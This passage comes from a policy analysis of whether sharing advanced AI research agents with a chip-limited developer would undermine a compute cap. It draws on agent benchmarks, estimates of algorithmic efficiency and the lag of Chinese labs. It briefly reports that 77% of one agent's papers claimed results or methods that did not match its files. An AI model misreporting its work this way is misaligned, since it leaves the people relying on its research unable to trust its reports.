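Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budgets, after studying the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, running each model six times on each task.

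Because two runs rarely finish with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn take the weaker run's final score and measure how long the stronger run took to reach it. If the expert finishes with a score after 40 hours that the model reached after 20, the model's multiplier for that run is 2. This works poorly when a model is far from human level, so they compare such models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result. They average the multipliers over runs and then over tasks.

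### Cheaper results and better results

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0).

Final scores improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model's work after the full 40 hours, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best human gets 1. These scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Opus 5.5 reached the expert's result with less than half the compute but finished only slightly ahead, with a score of 1.14.

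Diminishing returns would explain why the two measures differ so much. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, describes performance under a fixed chip budget with this formula:

performance = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = a × log(bt + 1) × log(cN + 1)

Here *t* is running time, *N* is the number of agents working in parallel, and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. After the early stages, each doubling of the running time adds about the same amount to *g*, but less and less to performance. If research on the TasteVal tasks behaves like this, an agent with a multiplier of 4 gains the equivalent of only two doublings of compute. The formula has diminishing returns built in, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

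Which measure matters to a provider depends on the aim of the agreement. If the provider wants to keep the recipient below a danger level that other developers have already passed, the multiplier is more relevant, because the recipient only needs to reach a known result with less compute. If the provider wants to stay ahead, the final score is a better guide to how far the recipient can get with its chips. The slow growth of final scores is therefore somewhat reassuring for a provider that wants to keep its lead, but much less so for one worried about the spread of existing capabilities.

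### What access would add

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested three Chinese models with downloadable weights (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5), and their results allow a rough estimate of the uplift. The last column of the table divides each multiplier by that of GLM 5.3, the strongest of the three.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score | Multiplier relative to GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
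| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 | 3.9 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | baseline | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 | 1.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 | 0.33–1.49 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.09 | 0.04–0.19 | 0.23 | 0.2 |

Switching from GLM 5.3 to Opus 5.5 would reduce the experimental compute a recipient needs by a factor of 3.9. The factor would be 5.1 for a recipient that uses Kimi K3, and about 26 for one that has only Kimi K2.5. These ratios are the closest available measure of the uplift from better experiments.

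In the illustrative case, a model above the danger level takes 500,000 chip-years to build, and the recipient has only 300,000. Suppose that figure is for a project in which GLM 5.3 plans the experiments and 90% of the compute goes to experiments, as in the estimate for OpenAI. The experiments then take 450,000 chip-years and the final training run takes 50,000. If using Opus 5.5 reduces the compute needed for experiments by a factor of 3.9, they take about 115,000 chip-years and the whole project takes about 165,000. The recipient could then build the dangerous model in about 20 months without acquiring more chips.

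The result depends heavily on how much compute goes to experiments, because the multiplier does not reduce the compute needed for the final training run. If the 500,000 chip-years were split evenly between experiments and the final run, the same factor of 3.9 would reduce the total to about 314,000, slightly more than the recipient has. The agreement would fail with any factor above 1.8 in the first case, but only with a factor of 5 or more under the even split. A provider would therefore need to know how the recipient divides its compute as well as how much it has.

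Sharing an older model would be much safer. Opus 4.8 improves on GLM 5.3 by a factor of only 1.4, and with the 90% split the project would still take about 366,000 chip-years. Opus 4.6 has a lower multiplier than GLM 5.3, so it would give the recipient no uplift in choosing experiments. Open models also improve (Kimi K3's multiplier is five times Kimi K2.5's), so the provider would have to keep repeating this comparison.

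The newest model's advantage also depends on how fast frontier models improve. A factor of 3.9 is about two doublings, or six months of progress at the recent rate. If progress returned to one doubling every 14 months and open models stayed six months behind, the factor would fall to about 1.3. Over a three-year agreement, the leading multiplier would grow about sixfold with a doubling time of 14 months and about 4,000-fold with a doubling time of three months. The second figure extends less than a year of data over three years, so it is not a reliable forecast. Still, a provider that signs today cannot reliably predict how much more research the newest model will get from a chip in the third year.

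### Thinking in place of experiments

The multiplier also rises when the same model thinks for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5.0 at several levels of reasoning effort and found that it used experimental compute more efficiently at each higher level. In one version, they did not let the model sit idle while an experiment ran until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. This made it about 1.4 times as efficient as its normal highest setting, at 53% greater total cost, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Under this rule, the model often predicted an experiment's result and decided what would justify stopping it early.

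A provider could limit uplift by capping how long a hosted model can think. At its lowest reasoning-effort setting, Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58, about the same as GLM 5.3. The comparison is rough because the analysis of reasoning effort used only six of the eight tasks, but it suggests that a cap could remove much of a hosted model's research advantage. The recipient might notice that it was getting a worse model and ask for more in return for its restraint.

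Agents would save even more compute if they could predict results well enough to skip experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 past experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and making the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it by October 2030. Predicting results is a modest version of the idea that enough labour could replace experiments entirely, and models still need to improve at it.

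The agents' own thinking also takes compute, which matters if the provider transfers the weights. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282. Of that, $100 went to 40 hours of chip time for experiments, at $2.50 an hour, and about $180 went to the Researcher, Coder and other agents. That $180 would buy another 72 chip-hours. API prices include the seller's profit, so a recipient running the weights itself would probably use fewer than 72 chip-hours on the agents. But for experiments this small, the agents could use as much of its compute as the experiments do, and the saving from better choices could disappear. For larger experiments, the agents' share should be much smaller. Pakhomov and colleagues consider the cost of an agent's tokens almost negligible compared with the cost of the chips its experiments run on.

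### How far the result carries over to frontier research

The intervals for Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 overlap, so the factor of 3.9 is uncertain. But most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models similarly, so the ratio between two models is probably more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn do not give an interval for the ratio, and they are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier.

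The biggest gap in the evidence is scale. All the experiments ran on one chip with a total budget of 40 hours, while the recipient in the illustrative case has 100,000 chips for three years. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated their analysis with smaller budgets, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 to 40 hours. This is reassuring over that fourfold range, but it is weak evidence about budgets millions of times larger.

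Methods that work in small experiments may also fail in large models. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of compute, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

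The budget was also serial: each Researcher ran one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 therefore means getting the same result in half the time on the same chips, which differs from getting it in the same time on half the chips because a researcher with more time can learn from one experiment before planning the next. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel experiments is probably growing faster than the serial one, but they did not measure it.

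These tasks had a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate, but real research rarely has such a clear measure of success. To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The human baseline was measured with the scoring method available, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with experts under the same conditions. More important for a provider, the better model kept its advantage. It was 8 times as efficient as the older one with the scoring method and about 9 times as efficient without it, although four tasks are too few to settle the matter.

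The agents mostly combined or adapted known methods. None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human solutions. The recent gains could therefore slow if further progress requires original ideas. The tasks also did not test another important research skill, choosing which problems to work on.

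There are also reasons to expect higher multipliers. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. A better harness might correct this without a better model. An average run by Opus 5.5 also cost only about a thirtieth as much as one by a human expert, which cost $9,123.

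A rising multiplier could also make AI progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9%, short of the required 15%, but they counted only the effect of AI on research labour. Jaffe and Sherburn find that each point now also makes experimental compute go about 15% further. They calculate that in a fully automated laboratory, the two effects together would be enough to sustain progress under most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers. If people still accounted for a third of research spending, the two effects would be enough only under the upper half of those values, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

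### When the agent is the bottleneck

Several studies from 2026 kept the agent the same and gave it more compute. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers, from idea to finished text. None met the standard of a leading conference. The researchers then had one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, repeat the eight topics that required GPUs, using an H100 instead of the slower RTX A6000. AI reviewers that could inspect the code and logs gave the new papers an average of 4.26 out of 10, compared with 4.51 before.

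Zhang and colleagues conclude that experimental design, rather than compute, held the agent back. The test is small, with three attempts per topic, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the faster setup had one H100 or eight. But the conclusion fits GPT-5.4's multiplier of only 0.21 in Jaffe and Sherburn's results. Kimi K2.5, another of the three agents, did not make full use of even the slower chip. It spent about four hours on each paper, compared with 13 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 77% of its papers claimed results or methods that did not match its files, a problem that more chips do not fix.

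*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) found similar limits in an agent based on GPT-5. The researchers gave it five problems from recent conference papers, with the original solutions removed, and a single A100 chip for 12 hours. It beat existing methods in only one of 15 runs, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours. Giving the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10 for model use did not improve the results. The agent also failed to match existing methods when told the main idea of the original solution. It struggled mainly with carrying out experiments, whether or not it had a good idea to test.

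In the same study, Garikaparthi and colleagues let the agent run several experiments in parallel, and it did worse. On one problem it started three training jobs, mistook their empty logs for failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. An agent like this would gain little from having many chips.

*RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents the same maximum budget of 1,000 chip-hours each to train a model. The chip-hours an agent used had almost no correlation with its model's progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 chip-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. GPT-6 Astra produced the best model by benchmark scores, closing 76% of the gap to a reference model from Nvidia. GLM 5.3 closed 52%, although it used more than 90% of its chip-hours. The lack of correlation does not show that compute is useless. Ten agents are a small sample, and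 each decided how much compute to use, so agents in difficulty may have used more.

The tools around a model can matter as well. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, using about 2,400 chip-hours. The agent progressed quickly, then stalled for dozens of experiments, and recovered after the researchers gave it access to research literature and let it make larger changes to the code. Several things changed at once in this single run, so it is weak evidence for the effect of any one tool. But it is another sign that the recipient might get more from its chips without help from the provider.

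Weak agents cannot use extra compute, which undermines the assumption that compute limits the recipient's progress at first. If it doesn't, a better shared model could achieve much more with the same chips. Better agents also keep benefiting from extra compute for longer. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved after 30 chip-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. A shortage of chips therefore limits the recipient more as its agents improve, and it protects a provider least when the recipient's own models are poor.

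## What a fixed number of chips is worth as methods improve

Better methods, like better agents, can get more research out of the same chips. AI developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. Many of these methods would reach the recipient without any agreement, so a limit on its chips loosens over time even if the provider shares nothing. This is a more basic problem for premise 3, which depends on the amount of research one chip supports staying stable.

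### How researchers estimate the gains

Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency also rises when developers use better training data. The simpler of two ways to estimate how fast it rises is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute each year, and measure how fast that compute falls. Few models perform at any one level, so the results are noisy. Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, mentions one estimate of a 30,000-fold gain per year. The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems, relating their performance to their compute and release date.

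*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the statistical approach for 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency rose about threefold a year. It assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false and accepts that correcting it could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. A cruder check gives a figure close to the original estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

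These figures cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later estimates also try to count post-training, which includes teaching a model to reason before it answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for the whole process. One is a factor of 3.5 a year, and the other is Ho's best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a median trend of 16 times a year. It forecasts about 20 times over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, so the 60 in the title is well above the central estimate. Critics replied that developers increasingly train models to do well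 on benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data. Newer models also tend to reason at length, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, nevertheless agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

Other estimates are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of 2.1 a year for large training runs and much less for small ones. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds a factor of about 1.6 when the training data and model size stay the same.

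Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months, but one is based on the falling price of using models, so it reflects the cost of running them rather than training them. For the same reason, Epoch AI's finding that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year is a poor guide to how long a limit on training will last.

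### How long a cap on chips lasts

If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the number of chips needed for a given result halves every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g* months. In the illustrative case, the recipient has 100,000 chips for three years, and a model above the danger level would take 500,000 chip-years with the methods known at signing. The table applies several of the estimates to this case.

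| Growth in efficiency per year | Source of the rate | Chips needed halve every | Chips that do the work of 100,000 after three years | Recipient can build the dangerous model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 18 months | 24,000 | 31 months |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 11 months | 11,000 | 25 months |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 7.6 months | 3,700 | 20 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 100 | 13 months |
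| 60× | MIRI | 2 months | fewer than 1 | 9 months |

The last column counts each chip-year at what it would have been worth on the day of signing. After *T* years, the recipient's total is:

100,000 × (*g*^*T* − 1) ÷ ln *g*

If efficiency triples every year, this comes to about 2.4 million signing-day chip-years by the end of the agreement, compared with the 300,000 that the provider counted. The recipient passes the cap of 500,000 after 20 months. The cap would hold for all three years only if efficiency grew by a factor of less than about 1.37 a year, which is slower than any rate in the table.

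The 60× row is not a realistic forecast for three years. It implies that half a chip could eventually do the work of 100,000, and a rate measured over a short period for models catching up with known results will probably not last that long. But the choice of rate matters less than one might expect, because even the slowest rate breaks the cap before the agreement ends, and going from 3 to 10 times a year brings that date forward by only seven months.

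The result depends more on which parts of the work the new methods make more efficient. The table assumes that they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the final training run by the same proportion. If only the final run needed less compute, and experiments took 90% of the original 500,000 chip-years, the recipient would still need 450,000 chip-years for experiments and could never finish in time. It seems too optimistic to assume that only the final run would improve. Experiments are mostly small training runs, so better methods should reduce the compute needed for many of them too, and a recipient that learns of a method from someone else does not have to repeat the failed attempts behind it.

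The gains probably won't run out during an agreement either. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate, with what they admit is a lot of guesswork, that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion after AI has fully automated AI research. They also estimate that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, even with a fixed stock of compute. Their model sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, and the speed-up would be smaller if experiments are a tighter bottleneck than that implies. All the rates in the table come from periods when people did most of the research.

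### Why the danger level is harder to protect than the lead

If both parties have the new methods, the provider keeps its tenfold advantage in effective compute however fast efficiency grows. But if efficiency triples every year, the recipient crosses the danger level 16 months before the agreement ends.

The lead does shrink when measured in time. A party with a tenth of the compute can match today's leading result once efficiency has grown tenfold, so a tenfold advantage is worth roughly 25 months if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, 12 months if it grows 10-fold and 7 months if it grows 60-fold. Faster improvement in methods therefore leaves the provider less time for safety work or defences, even if its share of the world's chips stays the same.

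Larger training runs have the opposite effect and can leave the recipient further behind. If frontier research needs experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips supports fewer experiments each year as those runs grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute by a factor of 4 to 5 per year since 2010.

Suppose the largest training run at signing takes 5,000 chip-years, and the recipient uses half its chips, or 50,000 chip-years a year, for experiments. If only full-size experiments are informative, it can run ten a year. If the largest training run grows fourfold each year, a full-size experiment will take 320,000 chip-years after three years, and the recipient could run one about every six years. It would then have almost no chance of making discoveries that matter at the frontier.

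But a recipient may only want a model as capable as the best one at signing. If methods become 3 times more efficient each year, the compute needed for that model falls from 5,000 chip-years to about 185 within three years. The same chips that are now nearly useless for frontier research can then run about 270 experiments a year at the full size of such a model, up from ten. If the danger level is close to what the best models could do at signing, the recipient's growing distance from the frontier does not protect the provider.

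Growth in frontier training runs is also less reliable than the historical average suggests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to one of the pieces in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In the example, the largest run would use almost a third of the provider's annual compute after three years, so it could not grow fourfold again without more chips.

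### Wider access and a lasting lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a general account of why the same improvement can both spread capabilities and preserve a lead. It adapts an argument about training data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020). Better efficiency has an access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance because it takes less investment, and a performance effect, where a given investment buys better performance.

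Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with large, moderate and very small budgets, and a "Capability X" that none of them can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the largest developer reaches it first, then the moderate one, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then, the largest developer has reached more advanced capabilities. If Capability X is dangerous, the largest developer's lead gives it time to prepare, but does not stop the others from acquiring the capability.

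This measure of efficiency includes cheaper hardware because it counts investment in money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A cap in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips, since a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. It does not adjust for better algorithms, so the cap can fail even if the recipient strictly obeys it.

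The leader's advantage depends on better performance remaining useful. Programs that read handwritten digits were over 99% accurate by the early 2000s, so extra compute can barely improve them, and small developers can catch up. Once a model is good enough to help design a particular weapon, a better model may be little more useful to an attacker. Whether the leader can still defend itself depends on the technology. A more advanced model might find software vulnerabilities before a weaker one can exploit them, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

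They also expect leaders to extend their advantage by investing more. That would widen a provider's lead under an agreement that limits only the recipient. But the lead would depend on continued expansion, so a provider that had promised to slow down would lose some of this benefit.

Their argument supports an access-for-restraint bargain better when the aim is to stay ahead than when it is to stop a capability from spreading. They conclude that overseeing the developers with the most compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The halving times give a rough idea of how long that time might be.

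### How new methods reach the recipient

The provider may keep some better methods secret, so the equal access assumed so far may not hold in practice. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. They think advances by leading developers now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

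Secrecy does more to extend the provider's lead than to keep the cap effective. Suppose the provider's efficiency triples each year while the recipient's only doubles. After three years, the provider's effective compute has grown from 10 times the recipient's to about 34 times. But the recipient still crosses the danger level after 26 months, only six months later than if the provider had shared everything.

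Sharing a model may also transfer methods. If the provider transfers the weights, the recipient can study the network's design, but not the data or procedure that produced it. A hosted agent reveals less about its own design, but it can explain published techniques and implement them in the recipient's training code. In the TasteVal tests, agents mostly combined or adapted known methods, which is the skill that a laboratory behind the frontier needs. The agent can also produce training data by filtering text or by writing examples for the recipient's own model to learn from (distillation).

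This last route could be important if much of the progress comes from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared open models' training recipes and datasets from 2019 with recent ones and found that better data contributed more than better recipes, though they call it naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. Open datasets already give a recipient some of these gains, but Ho adds that laboratories spend billions on data, including practice environments for post-training, and a rival cannot simply download those. A provider that wants to protect its methods would therefore have to restrict data production as well as questions about model design.

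### Whether the gains reach a recipient with few chips

The best defence of premise 3 is that many improvements may work only for developers with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with older and newer methods. They removed recent improvements to the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and compared it with the LSTM, which it replaced.

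Most individual changes saved less than half the compute, and the savings overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would have been a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes combined gave 7.9-fold. The Transformer's own advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scales.

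At the smallest scales, the total gain may be only about 20-fold over the same period, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the recipient in the illustrative case would not cross the danger level within three years.

If this is right, much of the measured progress in efficiency came from using a few old ideas with more compute, and a recipient that already uses Transformers and has a fixed stock of chips would not get those gains again. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters, using a series of ever larger models with one further improvement worth a constant factor of two. Efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. A provider that projects the historical rate onto a fixed stock of chips could therefore overestimate how fast the cap will loosen.

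Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility in 2024 and rejected it, because methods that scale better accounted for very little of the progress in their statistical model. Compute grew over time in their historical data, though, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a new method from that of using an old one at a larger scale. Experiments are better suited to this, but the LSTM tests stopped below 10^17 operations, and the conclusion concerns training runs about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test changes to data or post-training. Ho points out that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, so scale alone cannot explain the improvement.

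Even if the scale effect is real, the recipient's 100,000 chips are enough to benefit from every improvement that worked at the scale of GPT-4 or of the 2023 training run that Gundlach and colleagues consider. They put that run at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which one H100 could do in about a year at 40% of its peak speed. GPT-4 took over 10^25, which 100,000 chips could do in about three days at the same rate.

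A recipient with less compute than the provider would gain less from better methods. If the gain grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, from 20-fold at 10^16 operations to 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale, that factor is about 2.3. A provider with ten times the recipient's compute would then have about 23 times as much effective compute. This is a useful addition to the provider's lead, but the recipient's own efficiency would still rise.

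New methods might still appear that need more compute than the recipient has. Some give little benefit in small models or even make them worse, as Josephson points out. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose *A* starts at 1, the recipient's *T* is 1 and the provider's is 10, so their capabilities are 1 and 10. If *A* rises to 10, the provider's capability rises to 100 while the recipient's stays at 1. Premise 3 would hold completely from then on, and better algorithms would only widen the gap.

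Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on this. Laboratories may have found methods that favour large scales because they were expanding their compute and had reason to look for them. A developer that expected its compute to stay fixed would look for ways to do more with small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The recipient would have that incentive from the day it signed the agreement, and the provider's agents could help it search.

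## What laboratories short of chips have achieved

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese laboratories compete with American laboratories that have far more compute. For years, this has given them a strong incentive to do more with small training runs. Their record is the closest thing to a real-world test of whether scarce chips hold back AI research.

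### How far behind they are

Many Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so analysts often use the lag of open-weight models to estimate the Chinese lag. The two lags are not quite the same, because some open models are American and Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which that model could still have matched the best closed model. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as a match if it scores higher than the closed model in just 5% of randomly resampled versions of the data. If the open model has to score higher outright, the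 2026 lag grows to six months.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of the gap, because developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public benchmarks and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

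The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found the same problem in DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind the frontier by DeepSeek's own results, but eight months behind by CAISI's. V4 Pro scored 97% on competition maths problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

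GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), came closer. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it matched a US model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in skill at cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests, using both short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and long attacks on simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

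| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, 2023 to October 2025, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
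| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |

In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on the evaluation site Arena. K3 trailed the best US models on tests of harder skills. When UK AISI and CAISI had models attack a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. In tests on 41 known software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so in 20 cases on average. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall.

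A lag of four to eight months gives a short but useful lead to a provider that wants to stay ahead. It is much less useful to a provider that wants to keep a recipient below a danger level. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and only four publicly released closed models had completed it before K3 in the institutes' tests.

### A tenfold shortage and a lag of months

The lag is surprisingly short for laboratories with so little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and its Chinese competitor MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

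A tenfold shortage means a lag of about 25 months if efficiency triples each year and the stock of chips stays fixed, as calculated earlier. But Chinese laboratories have added chips. If their compute had grown fourfold a year, as frontier training runs have, their effective compute would have grown 12-fold a year, and a tenfold shortage would put them about 11 months behind. The measured lag is shorter than either figure. It corresponds to a shortage of between 1.4-fold and 5-fold, depending on the growth rate and the lag chosen, so something must have made up for the rest of the tenfold shortage.

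Better training explains some of the difference. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train and scores 133 on the Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released a year later, took about 4.2 × 10^24, or 27% more, and scores 146. That 13-point rise is slightly bigger than the one from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The comparison leaves out the experiments behind the newer model and the extra compute it uses to reason before it answers, but the result is still hard to reconcile with premise 3.

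The figures do not show where these improvements came from. DeepSeek may have discovered better methods, copied them from others, or trained on the answers of stronger models. The source matters a great deal to a provider deciding whether to share its own models.

### What the laboratories and their rivals say

In *2028* (2026), an essay on the contest for AI leadership, Anthropic argues that scarce compute holds Chinese laboratories back. It says their lag is short because they have talented staff, evade the chip controls and use American models without authorisation, both by training on the models' answers and by using the models as research tools. Anthropic says the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed off both the chips and the models. That is close to the 11 to 25 months that a tenfold shortage of compute would suggest.

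In the essay, Anthropic also argues that scarcity will not make Chinese laboratories inventive enough to catch up. It reasons that better algorithms multiply the value of compute, but laboratories need compute to discover them, so the side with more chips will also find more improvements. This is premise 2 applied to competition between countries. However, Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with these laboratories, says that they have copied its models, and wants tighter controls.

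Chinese executives have made similar complaints. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu saying that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese laboratories name compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for the shortage. It also quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying restricted US chips "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy more American chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, just as Chinese officials have a reason to call the controls futile.

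Moonshot's behaviour is better evidence, because the company lost customers to the shortage. It stopped accepting new users a few days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But this was a shortage of inference compute. Moonshot had found enough compute to build the model, but not enough to serve everyone who wanted it.

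Other observers give the laboratories more credit for their own work. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers point to Kimi K3's technical innovations. Epoch AI mentions two innovations from DeepSeek: a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and a method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that takes less compute. A laboratory with little compute may also be more willing to try risky ideas, since it loses less when a training run fails.

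However, Epoch AI doubts that talent and efficiency explain the short lag. American laboratories also have excellent researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does. The biggest advances, including large language models built on the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a better method, its American competitors can adopt it and still have their tenfold advantage in compute.

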